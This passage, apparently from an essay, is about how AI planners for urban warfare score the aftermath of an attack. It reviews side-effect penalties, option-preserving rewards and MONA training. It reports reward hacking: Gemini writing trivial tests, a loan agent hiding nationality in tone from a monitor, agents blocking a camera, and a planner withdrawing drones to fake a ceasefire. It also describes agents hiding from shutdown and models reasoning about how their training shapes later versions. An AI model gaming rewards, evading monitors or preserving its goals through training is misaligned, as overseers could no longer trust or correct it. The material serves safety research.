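Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. In this example the staff would be disappointed but no worse off, because all the plans are equally good. The curse causes harm when some plans are better than others.

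Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 300 units. If the planner compares only Plan F and Plan S, it picks F less than 2% of the time, because the errors are rarely large enough to hide the true gap of 920 units. If it instead compares one version of Plan S with 1,000 versions of Plan F, each with its own error, the version of F with the most favorable error looks about 970 units better than it is. The planner then picks some version of F slightly more than half the time, even though the estimator is just as accurate as before.

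With 1,000 versions of each plan, luck would help both kinds equally and Plan S would almost always win. But a search that starts from low combat costs will probably find many more plans like F, which gives them more chances to win by luck. This effect is weaker when the plans are closely related, because they would share much of their error. However, a learning agent can also move toward whatever the estimator overrates over millions of steps. If the estimator counts standing substations, the agent may learn to spare the substations and cut the lines between them.

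One remedy is to discount the estimates. If the true severity of the aftermath varies between plans about as much as the errors do, then on average half of any apparent advantage is error, and the planner should count only half of it. This doesn't change which plan appears to have the mildest aftermath, but it limits how much the planner will sacrifice in combat for an advantage that may not exist.

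The staff can also have a second team, with different data and methods, estimate the aftermath of the winning plan. If the plan won because the first estimate erred in its favor, there is no reason to expect the second to do the same. This check works best if the staff use it only once. If they keep sending plans to the second team until one passes, they are in effect searching for a plan that both teams overrate.

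### Prices from a higher headquarters

A squad's planner can't work out what ten years without electricity would cost, but it could use a price that somebody else has worked out. A higher headquarters could run a long, coarse simulation of the campaign and its aftermath, and calculate how much the total cost rises if the city loses its grid, a bridge or a hospital. It would then send these numbers down as a terminal value:

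$$V(s_{\text{end}}) = -(p_1 d_1 + p_2 d_2 + \dots)$$

where $d_i$ is the damage to item $i$ in the final state and $p_i$ is its price. With a price of 960 units on the grid, a planner that stops at the ceasefire scores Plan F at 1,060 and Plan S at 140. It leaves out the 240 units of losses that occur under both plans, which don't affect the choice.

The values have to be in the units that the lower planner uses. In AGAMOTTO, each friendly soldier lost subtracts 0.50 points, and shelling a house with three enemy soldiers inside would earn 1.35. If headquarters considered the loss of an occupied house as bad as the loss of three friendly soldiers, the penalty would be 1.50, and an agent that could tell which houses are occupied would have reason to leave this one alone. If headquarters considered it only as bad as the loss of two, the penalty would be 1.00 and the agent would shell the house.

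A value that is correct when one unit acts alone can be wrong when several act at once. Suppose three bridges lead into a town. Losing one does 20 points of harm, but losing all three cuts the town off and does 1,000. Headquarters tells each of three units to value the bridge in its area at 20 points, and each unit can save 30 points of combat losses by destroying its bridge. All three do so. Together they save 90 points and cause 1,000 points of harm, although each applied its value correctly. Headquarters would have to revise the values as reports came in, or simply order one of the units to leave its bridge standing.

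Valuing the state in which the fighting ends requires both estimating the harm and deciding how much weight to give it. Engineers and doctors can estimate how long the power would be out and how many people would die as a result, but they have no special authority to decide how many of the city's residents count for as much as one of the attacking force's soldiers. Under NATO doctrine, the political-strategic level defines the end state, so that level is the natural place to set the weight too. A commander whose career depends on the battle has a reason to give the harm little weight. If nobody sets the weight, the contractor's default applies, which is zero in the combat simulators.

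Officials don't have to agree on an exact figure. Any value above 40 units for the grid leads to Plan S, so an official who values it at 100 and one who values it at 2,000 can approve the same plan. Omissions, such as a hospital valued at zero, are also easier to notice in a written list than in a reward function.

Headquarters could avoid prices altogether with a fixed requirement, such as "the grid must work at the end". The table compares this with a correct price and one that is much too low, for different costs of sparing the grid:

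| Extra combat cost of sparing the grid | Price of 200 | Price of 960 | Fixed requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Spares it | Spares it | Spares it |
| 500 | Wrecks it | Spares it | Spares it |
| 2,000 | Wrecks it | Wrecks it | Spares it |

On the example's scale, the penalty of 960 leads to the lower total loss in every row. The low penalty fails in the second row, and the requirement fails in the third, where the attacker takes 2,000 units of losses to prevent 960. A requirement is therefore safer when nobody trusts the estimate behind the penalty and sparing the grid is unlikely to cause very large losses. It also leaves the planner no overly favorable estimate to exploit, although the planner could still exploit a weak test of whether the grid works.

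Requirements have their own faults. If the grid must deliver four-fifths of its pre-war power, the planner can destroy the other fifth without penalty. Walker warns that setting the wrong end condition distorts a plan in ways that are hard to measure. A requirement may also become impossible to meet. If the enemy blows up the power station on the first day, no plan qualifies, and a program that only searches for qualifying plans returns nothing.

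Headquarters can use both, for example by requiring power for hospitals and water pumps and setting a penalty for damage to the rest of the grid. The laws of war forbid some attacks no matter how many losses they would prevent. These prohibitions should be requirements, because a planner will accept a penalty whenever the gain is larger. When no plan can meet a requirement, the program should report this and leave the decision to the commander.

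## Rewarding planners for keeping future options open

Fixed penalties for damage work only if someone has listed everything a plan might damage and decided how much each loss should count. Researchers who study side effects have looked for ways to avoid both tasks. Their methods score a final state by what the agent or other people could still do from there, without predicting what anyone will do.

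### The future-task bonus

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because the agent may later have other work to do in the same place. An agent that breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room can't put flowers in that vase afterward. They therefore add a bonus to the reward in each state $s$:

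$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s)$$

The sum runs over possible future tasks, each of which requires the agent to reach a particular state. $F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next, and Krakovna and colleagues make every task equally likely. $V_i^*(s)$ measures how well the agent could do task $i$ starting from $s$. If the quickest route takes $N$ steps, the value is $\gamma^N$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the value is 1 for a task that needs no further steps, 0.37 for one that needs 100 steps, and 0 for an impossible one.

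$D(s)$ is 1 in a terminal state and $1-\gamma$ in any other. This treats discounting as a random ending, with a $1-\gamma$ chance after each step that the next task begins. As long as the agent's options stay the same, the bonus doesn't affect when it stops, because the small shares it collects along the way and the discounted final bonus add up to what it would have received by stopping at once. A combat planner would have no reason to prolong a war for the bonus, and it would have a reason to end one that was destroying options.

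The weight $\beta$ sets the importance of future tasks relative to the current one. Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest weight that still lets the agent complete its current task.

They tested the bonus in small grid worlds. In one, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. In another, a box blocks the way, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner for good. In a third, the agent collects coins and can reach them faster by shoving boxes against the walls. The table shows the average number of side effects per episode:

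| Bonus | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For future tasks, exact calculation | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| For future tasks, neural network estimate | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The bonus for being able to return to the start fails when the task itself requires something irreversible. Once the agent collects a coin, it can't return to the starting state and loses the whole bonus, so the bonus gives it no reason to be careful with the boxes. Similarly, a planner rewarded for being able to restore the pre-war situation would lose its bonus at the first death. The future-task bonus shrinks with each option lost, so an agent that has to break some things still has a reason to spare the rest.

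The exact calculation ran out of memory with three boxes and three coins. A city has far more possible states, so staff would have to write a short list of tasks by hand.

### The two plans with a task bonus

Suppose the staff list ten civil tasks, such as running the hospital, pumping drinking water and reopening the schools. Plan F leaves 3 of them achievable and Plan S leaves 9. If each achievable task adds $w$ units to the score, Plan F scores $-100 + 3w$ and Plan S scores $-140 + 9w$. The planner picks Plan S only when $6w$ is more than 40, so each task must add more than about 6.7 units.

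The staff can make this comparison without forecasting ten years of power cuts, but to set the right weight per task they would need the very forecast that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. In the example, the six extra tasks stand for 960 units of avoided losses, so the right weight would be 160 per task. A weight of 10 is high enough to choose between these two plans, but the six tasks would then count for only 60 units, and the planner would still wreck the grid to save 61 units in combat.

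Under Krakovna and colleagues' rule, the choice of weight depends on what counts as completing the current task. If it means only ending the fighting, both plans complete it, and the weight can rise until the planner accepts almost any combat losses to save one school. If it means ending the fighting with the fewest possible losses, the weight has to stay below 6.7, and the planner picks Plan F. The distinction hardly mattered in the grid worlds, where being careful took only a few extra steps.

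A list of tasks can protect things that a list of objects might omit. For example, pumping drinking water requires pumps, pipes, electricity and a crew, so a planner that destroys any of these loses credit for the task, even if nobody thought to assign a value to the pipes. The simulator still has to represent that water travels through the pipes.

The discount factor inside the bonus shrinks the credit for slow tasks. At 0.99 a day, the planner gets almost no credit for a hospital that needs a year of grid repairs, so it rightly treats wrecking the grid as losing nearly the whole task. But it also gets almost no credit for clearing mines from farmland, whether that takes two years or six, so it has almost no reason to lay fewer mines.

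### Guarding options against other people

An agent that earns a bonus for keeping future tasks possible also has a reason to stop other people from using things up. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a grid world with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer do any future task that involves it. The agent took the dish off the belt in every episode, although this didn't help with its own task.

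They call this behavior interference. To define it, they set the reward for the current task to zero and choose a baseline policy that represents what happens by default, such as doing nothing. If some other policy then earns a larger bonus than the baseline, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

Their fix compares the agent's state with the state that the baseline would have reached in the same number of steps. An imaginary second agent starts from the baseline state, and a future task pays only when both agents have finished it. If the first needs $N$ steps and the second needs $N'$, the value of the task becomes

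$$V_i^*(s, s') = \gamma^{\max(N,\,N')}$$

A task that would have been impossible by default now earns no reward, so the agent has no incentive to rescue the sushi. Interference fell from 1 per episode to 0 with the exact calculation, and from 0.64 to 0.05 with the neural network. The number of side effects in the other grids stayed the same.

Krakovna and colleagues prove that comparing outcomes with and without the agent removes its incentive to interfere when nothing is random. The comparison is harder when events are random. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase in 10% of cases. The agent should leave the visitor alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%, so it needs to know which case it is in. A simulator can replay the same random events with and without the agent, but it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator. A military planner could make the comparison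 in its simulated battles, though the real battle would unfold differently.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility

Two earlier methods penalize lost options instead of rewarding the ones that remain. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the agent's state $s$ with a baseline state $s'$:

$$d(s, s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x} \max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\, 0\big)$$

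$R(s;x)$ is how easily the agent can reach state $x$ from $s$, and $|S|$ is the number of possible states. The penalty is the average loss of reachability, so breaking a hundred vases incurs a larger penalty than breaking one. In a deterministic environment, the future-task bonus with a baseline creates the same incentives as this penalty.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, replaces the states with a set of other objectives that the agent might have had. For an action $a$ in state $s$, the penalty is proportional to

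$$\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

where $Q_i$ is the best return the agent could go on to earn under objective $i$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for that step. The objectives can be random. In one grid world, five randomly generated ones were enough to prevent the side effect, probably because wrecking something useful makes many different objectives harder to achieve.

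The penalty covers gains in options as well as losses. If it covered only losses, an agent about to be shut down could hide from its operators without penalty, since hiding would increase its options. In the city, though, it would penalize the planner for repairing a water main as well as for breaking one.

This method can also fail badly at the end of an episode. When Turner and colleagues set the penalty weight above 1, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could earn no reward for any other objective, so finishing counted as losing every option at once. A combat planner could avoid a ceasefire for the same reason if the ceasefire were coded as a terminal state. The future-task method avoids this problem because its next task begins in the state where the last one ended.

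*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die on their own. On one task, the agent caused 39% as many side effects as an ordinary agent and earned slightly more reward. On another it caused 63% as many and earned less reward, and on a third it caused three quarters as many. When the penalty for side effects was weighted heavily, the agent stopped moving.

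### Counting other people's options

These methods measure what the agent could still do, which can differ greatly from what the residents could do. An army has engineers, fuel and portable bridges. Suppose that, with the army's equipment, 8 of the 10 civil tasks remain achievable under Plan F and 9 under Plan S. The planner then picks Plan S only if each task is worth more than 40 units, even though residents on their own could manage only 3 under Plan F.

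Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, count other agents' prospects instead. When the episode ends in state $s'$, the agent's reward includes

$$\gamma\,\alpha \sum_V P(V)\, V(s')$$

where each $V$ is a guess at how well others will do from that state, $P(V)$ is its probability, and $\alpha$ is a "caring coefficient" that the designer sets.

In another version, the agents work at the same time and the first receives a share of the second's rewards as they arrive. Both need the only key to a factory. If the first agent leaves with the key, it scores −24 and the second scores −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the second's by 90, so any coefficient above 1/90 makes the first agent return it. Sparing the grid is similar because a small loss for one side prevents a much larger loss for those who come after.

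In the end-of-episode version, an agent that faces a large penalty for the state it leaves behind can avoid the penalty by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues show that the agent will finish if every step carries a penalty, there is no discounting, and finishing is always possible. A daily penalty for fighting would meet the first condition, but it would also bring back the incentive to pass off a lull as peace.

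Rewarding an assistant for keeping people's options open also requires deciding how much each person counts. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to help one user in small grids that also contained a bystander. Depending on the assistant's abilities and training, the bystander had less control over its own future than with a randomly acting assistant in 27% to 96% of layouts. This happened most often when the assistant could freeze the bystander in place. Training the assistant to value both people's control equally increased the bystander's control in about half of the affected layouts, but left the user significantly worse off. Yang and colleagues note that there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize". Their measure of control also has a short horizon of only three steps.

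Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose an objective that gives the most weight to people with the fewest options in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They measure a person's power by how many goals that person could attain, and a parameter $\xi$ sets how strongly the objective protects the weakest. Suppose several people can each choose between two goals, and a plan takes that choice away from one of them. No gain to $2^{\xi}-1$ of the others (three people if $\xi$ is 2) can make up for that loss. Such an objective could protect a city district from a plan that would black it out while making life easier everywhere else in the city. It also counts everybody alike, including enemy soldiers. The work is theoretical so far, and they have yet to test it at scale.

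### Few tests on language models

Researchers have hardly tested option-preserving rewards on language-model agents, although such agents cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 leading models office tasks involving email, calendars and tickets, and 15.2% of the runs included an unauthorized action. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), coding agents averaged more than 95% accuracy on their tasks but completed only 37% of them safely.

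*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on agents whose favors for one team harmed an absent team. The penalty cut the share of harmful favors from 43.9% to 24.1% in situations designed to tempt the agents, partly because they did fewer favors overall. But the researchers had identified the harm beforehand, so the result doesn't show that counting options would catch harms nobody had listed.

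Overman and Bayati (2026) ran the closest test in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They modeled their penalty on attainable utility preservation but replaced the auxiliary objectives with scores from smaller language models. In a text adventure, the method cut the rate of ethical violations from 21.5% to 10.9%, with a modest loss of reward. It needs a default action known to be safe, and Overman and Bayati consider it less suited to very rare catastrophes. A war planner would often have no safe default, and some of the worst outcomes it has to avoid are rare.

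### Whose options a war should leave open

Armed forces fight largely to take options away from the enemy. If a planner is penalized for losing access to any reachable state, destroying an enemy battalion would incur a large penalty, because it rules out every state in which the battalion still exists. The designer has to leave the enemy's military options out of the penalty or give them a negative weight. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that someone could misuse their caring coefficient by setting it to diminish others' well-being or agency, but a combat planner's specification would include such a setting.

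The power grid serves both sides of this ledger. Suppose that sparing it also leaves two enemy military tasks achievable, such as running air-defense radars, and that each subtracts $v$ units from the score. Plan S is then better only if

$$6w - 2v > 40$$

With $w$ at 10, the planner picks Plan F as soon as $v$ exceeds 10. Subtracting for the radars may make sense during the fighting, but if the designer keeps that negative weight in the final score after a lasting settlement, the planner will continue to treat the city's electricity as a threat.

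Doing nothing is a poor baseline when the enemy is acting too. Suppose that without an attack, the enemy would demolish the grid, leaving the same 3 civil tasks achievable as Plan F does. The correction that protects the sushi customer now removes all credit for the 6 other tasks that Plan S preserves. Both plans earn $3w$, so the planner picks Plan F at any weight. The residents would still lose their electricity, even if the attacker is arguably not to blame for damage the enemy would have done anyway. The prediction about the enemy could also be wrong, in which case the planner would wreck a grid that would have survived.

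Comparing each action with a single step of inaction doesn't solve this. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. The agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. Similarly, almost anything a squad under fire does may look harmless compared with standing still.

A step-by-step baseline can also remove an agent's reason to undo damage. In the 2020 paper's example, an agent opens a door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. An army that opened a dam's gates to flood a road would likewise have no reason to close them before the water reached the next town. Comparing with the state that would exist if the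 agent had done nothing from the start avoids this, but brings back the problem of the enemy's demolition.

The staff could choose a more realistic baseline, such as holding the current front line or following a plan the commander has already approved. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of baseline to later work. In a war, that choice would be political as well as technical, because the baseline determines which damage is attributed to the attacker.

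Some harm doesn't remove any of the listed options. A planner gets the same credit for a hospital that can still treat patients whether the attack killed 10 residents or 1,000. The staff would have to count deaths and injuries separately from the options.

### Hard limits

A fixed requirement, such as a working power grid at the end of the fighting, needs no weight or baseline. Constrained optimization is the search for the best plan that meets such requirements. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) argues that an agent should first rule out actions that exceed a limit on harm, then use its own objective to choose among the rest.

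Limits work well when designers know exactly what the agent must avoid, as Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018, but they are too rigid as a general rule against side effects. A rule that the agent must always be able to restore the starting state would forbid making an omelette or fighting any battle, because neither can be undone.

The laws of war already provide some limits. Hospitals have special protection, which they lose only in narrow circumstances, and a planner can store their locations in a list. A power station is harder to classify. It can be a lawful target if it supports the enemy's military operations, but the attacker must then judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If that estimate stops at the ceasefire, as the score does, it leaves out most of the harm from the power cuts, and Plan F may pass.

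Fixed limits also protect only what somebody has listed. If the staff forbid attacks on the power station and the hospital, the planner can still destroy the fuel depot that supplies the water pumps. Turner and colleagues observed in 2020 that writing a complete set of constraints is difficult for the same reason as writing a complete reward. A credit for being able to pump drinking water would give the planner a reason to spare the depot, if the simulator models the pumps' dependence on the depot and the credit outweighs the combat losses that destroying it would prevent.

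## Short-horizon training with far-sighted human approval

An officer who reviews a plan may notice the fuel depot that nobody put on a list. Some AI safety researchers want to build this kind of judgment into training. They limit how far ahead an agent learns to plan from its own results, and rely on people to judge the consequences beyond that. This approach uses a short horizon as a safety measure, even though a short horizon also leads a planner to wreck the city's grid.

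An agent trained on final outcomes learns whatever sequence of actions raises the score, whether or not anyone understands why it works. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a move that leads to a win is good even if it baffles people. But a military score only approximates what people want, so a baffling strategy with a high score might be brilliant or might exploit a fault in the score, and the overseers may be unable to tell which.

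*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking as getting a high reward in a way that the designers would not want if they understood it. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that produce the high reward only in combination. For example, the planner that loses 1 unit a day until it passes the 14-day test for the end of combat can withdraw the drones that report engagements. This cuts its expected penalty from 74 units to 14, even though the fighting continues. Ordinary training credits the withdrawal with the 60-unit reduction. An overseer might see nothing wrong, since drones need maintenance and two weeks without reported engagements would look like good news.

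### How MONA works

In ordinary reinforcement learning, credit for a late success flows back to the early steps that made it possible. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", cuts off that flow and substitutes an overseer's judgment. The policy should choose

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a\,[\,r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\,]$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

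During training, the agent plays through an episode as usual. The overseer, which can be a person, an AI model or a formula, gives each action an approval score for how useful it looks for the rest of the task, without seeing the action's results. The learning code then splits the episode into one-step episodes and updates the agent using only each step's reward and approval score. The agent can still learn long plans, but it does so because each step looked good to the overseer. Ordinary chatbot training, in which people rate single replies, works in much the same way.

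Under MONA, withdrawing the drones earns only that day's reward plus whatever approval it gets, so the 60 units do not affect the decision. An officer who wants to know where the enemy is will probably not approve. MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as forging the report on day 14, so Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. They also prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for instance by misleading the overseer.

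### Three tests and a partial replication

Farquhar and colleagues built three small environments in which they expected ordinary training to go wrong. Ordinary training and the short-horizon method received the same feedback at each step, and differed only in whether later rewards counted toward earlier actions.

In the coding task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem and then a program. It earns a reward for the share of those tests the program passes. Another model scores the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to exploit this omission. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate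 set of good tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but did better on the separate tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was already too good at such problems for training to show any improvement.

The feedback gave the MONA agent no credit for varied tests either. It apparently kept writing them because it had no reason to stop. But a planner does have a reason to wreck the city's grid, because doing so saves 40 units during the fighting itself. If the whole attack counts as one step, a MONA planner without approval picks Plan F, just as an ordinary planner does.

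In the loan task, Gemini rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it using only the rewritten text. The researchers set up the data so that the "correct" answer always matches nationality but matches the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. A correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong one scores −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4.

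The ordinary agent scored above 0.4. It described similar finances more gloomily for English applicants than for Welsh ones and then based its decision on the tone, while a monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the swap made no difference. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid nationality in its tone. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

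The camera task takes place on a four-by-four grid, where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both boxes and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates for neural-network agents from the data that the original team released, and then trained new agents with a less reliable overseer:

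| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box, as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, approval learned from examples | 0% | 11.9% |

Perfect approval came from a formula that already contained the right way to do the task. Heath replaced it with two simple programs trained on examples to predict good behavior and hacking. The bottom row shows the best result, from a run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the zero is weak evidence of safety. A full-length run could produce a competent agent or one that hacks.

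Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the behavior. MONA can therefore remove the hack as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

### What a short horizon costs

MONA agents earn less measured reward almost by definition. In the camera task, the hack earns 2 points and the intended behavior earns 1, before a small penalty for each step. But the researchers designed all three tasks so that the extra reward was undeserved. None of the experiments measures what MONA loses when a strategy that people can't understand is better. Farquhar and colleagues expect a loss in such cases, and think a move like AlphaGo's would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

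In theory, the quality of the overseer's approval limits how well a MONA agent can perform. With perfect approval, MONA finds the best possible policy. If the approval correctly predicts how well an expert would do from the next state onward, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because at every step it picks the best action assuming the expert will take over afterward.

In the sortie example, a planner trained on one strike at a time without approval never bombs an airfield, and it ends a ten-strike campaign at −20 units instead of 46. It chooses the better order only if the approver values each early airfield sortie at more than 1 unit. The approver must therefore supply ordinary military foresight as well as concern for the aftermath.

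Designers can reduce this burden by letting the agent optimize over several steps and using approval to account for later effects. A horizon of four strikes is long enough to make bombing the airfields worthwhile. But if strikes are daily, it is too short to reward withdrawing the drones, which helps only after two weeks.

Farquhar and colleagues found a similar range in the camera task. Longer horizons improved performance until the agent could plan far enough ahead to hack. When blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons remained safe. Designers won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously. Even a cautious guess doesn't guarantee safety, because an agent may take the first half of a hack when that half is rewarded on its own, and then find the second half within its horizon.

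### Keeping results out of the approval

Approval protects against multi-step hacks only if it doesn't depend on what the agent's actions achieve. In another version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made a loan decision from each rewritten application, and approval depended on the result. The hack came back because the agent learned to write in a tone that swayed the copy.

This conflicts with the most obvious remedy for an objective that stops too early, which is to simulate the aftermath and score the planner on it. Scoring simulated results gives the planner a reason to exploit whatever the simulator gets wrong, over as many steps as that takes. Farquhar and colleagues list six sources of approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe. The middle column applies them to the city:

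| Source of approval | In the city | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How the overseer would finish the task | An officer approves steps that would help the officer's own plan | Rules out good plans that the officer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer's prediction of an action's value | An officer judges in advance whether sparing the grid will help | The officer may be wrong |
| A stronger predictor | A research team or prediction market forecasts the aftermath | May predict a high score without revealing that it comes from a hack |
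| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | Officers play out the rest of the war | The planner can nudge them into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The planner plays out the war and the aftermath | Almost the same incentives as ordinary training |
| The real outcome | The staff wait ten years | The same as ordinary training |

Staff could still learn from simulations without scoring the planner on them. They could study what happens to cities that lose power, decide what a working grid is worth, and judge each plan without running it through the simulator. Their figure, like a terminal value set in advance, wouldn't respond to anything the planner did later. The planner could exploit a mistake in the figure, but only by causing damage that the staff can see in the plan.

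### Officers as approvers

MONA suits a staff that already approves an operation stage by stage. The approver's judgment then does the work of a price from headquarters, and the planner chooses Plan S only if the approver values the grid at more than 40 units. The true figure of 960 leaves plenty of room for error, but some quite ordinary approvers would still fall short:

| Approver | Value placed on the grid | Planner's choice |
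|---|---|---|
| Counts all 120 months | 960 | S |
| Counts the first year | 96 | S |
| Counts the first two months | 16 | F |
| Expects crews to repair the grid within four months | 32 | F |
| Counts all 120 months, but gives residents' losses a thirtieth of the weight of the attacker's | 32 | F |

The approver who considers only two months has much the same horizon as a combat score, so adding that human changes little. The last approver may understand the aftermath well but expect promotion for keeping combat losses low. An armed force could assign approval to people who will have to run the city afterward, or to officers outside the combat command. Judging approvers by how the city fares would be slower, and most of them would have moved to other posts before the results came in.

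Random errors do less damage than shared ones. If officers disagree widely about the grid but their estimates average well above 40, training on many of their judgments will probably still favor Plan S. But if none of them knows that the water pumps depend on the grid, asking more officers won't help.

The planner can also influence the approver. An agent could explain its actions before the overseer scores them, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this makes single-step hacking more likely. The planner can lower an approver's figure from 960 to 32 simply by claiming that crews can repair the grid in four months. The staff should get such estimates from someone other than the planner.

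Speed is a harder problem. Training an agent for TigerClaw took 70 million steps, and an officer approving one per second would need more than two years of working nonstop. Approving whole stages is more practical. Ten thousand simulated operations with six stages each would need 60,000 judgments, which ten officers could finish in about three months at five minutes per judgment. With AGAMOTTO, the agent trains for six hours, so a squad leader making one judgment a minute could make only 360, and the leader has other things to do. A program trained beforehand on officers' judgments would have to judge in the leader's place, and Heath's experiment suggests how much ability an agent can lose that way.

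If staff review stages only during the operation, they can veto a stage, but the planner's training is no safer. A planner trained on long-run results has an incentive to make each stage look acceptable while preparing something the staff would reject if they saw all of it. To remove that incentive, training has to include the staff's approvals and exclude later results.

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time because they thought the systems were too weak and the stakes too low to justify the loss of performance. They made an exception for cases where people can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitoring to catch them. Planning an attack on a city seems a strong candidate for this exception.

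### Goals that reach beyond the episode

MONA removes an incentive from training, but a trained system may still pursue goals that training never directly rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the researcher Richard Ngo's objection that a model trained myopically might learn to optimize over the long term on its own.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, describes how this could happen. If developers train a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes, it could instead learn the goal of collecting as many as possible over all time, and score just as well. Training can't penalize what the model would do in the eleventh minute, because nothing that happens then affects the updates. Similarly, a planner trained to destroy enemy units before a ceasefire could learn the goal of destroying them whenever it can. Both goals would produce similar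 scores in episodes that end at the ceasefire, but very different advice the day after. The planner could learn the longer-term goal without learning any concern for the city.

Far-sighted approval might even encourage such goals. Carlsmith gives the example of a company that immediately rewards a model for actions that seem likely to raise long-term profit. If the company judges well, the highest-scoring policy may be to actually pursue long-term profit. Officers who reward care for the aftermath could similarly produce a planner that pursues the city's welfare over many years. The officers might welcome that, but the planner would again have a reason to make long plans they don't understand.

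The episode boundary designers intend may also differ from the one enforced in training. Carlsmith describes an agent that can take 1 point each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent, with each day labeled an episode. In experiments by David Krueger and colleagues, agents trained with one common method learned to take the point. Agents trained with another method, which was supposed to ignore rewards from later episodes, sometimes learned to give the 10 points away, and two of the five agents Carlsmith shows did so almost 90% of the time.

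Selecting among agents can have the same effect. If a contractor trains many planners through a series of linked battles and keeps the one that does best in the last battle, the contractor favors planners that sacrifice earlier battles to do better in the last. Designers would therefore have to check what carries over between episodes, such as surviving units, and how they choose which planner to keep.

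A language model can at least reason past the end of an episode. Højmark and Newman (2026), of the AI deception-testing organization Apollo Research, describe a model from the Chinese company Z.ai in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. In routine tests that never mentioned training, the model occasionally considered that a bad action now might make similar actions more likely in future versions, and took this into account when deciding what to do. The researchers' best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about how to earn rewards during reinforcement learning.

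In the examples Højmark and Newman found, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. They warn that similar reasoning could help a model preserve bad goals by behaving well until training ends. Occasional reasoning of this kind doesn't show that GLM-5.3 has a lasting goal of its own, and they didn't test whether shorter episodes or MONA would prevent such reasoning.

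Testers could look for such goals by letting some simulations continue after the ceasefire without scoring them. A planner that keeps attacking, or starts positioning units for the next war, may have learned a goal that its training episodes were too short to reveal. But a model that reasons about its own training might recognize the test.
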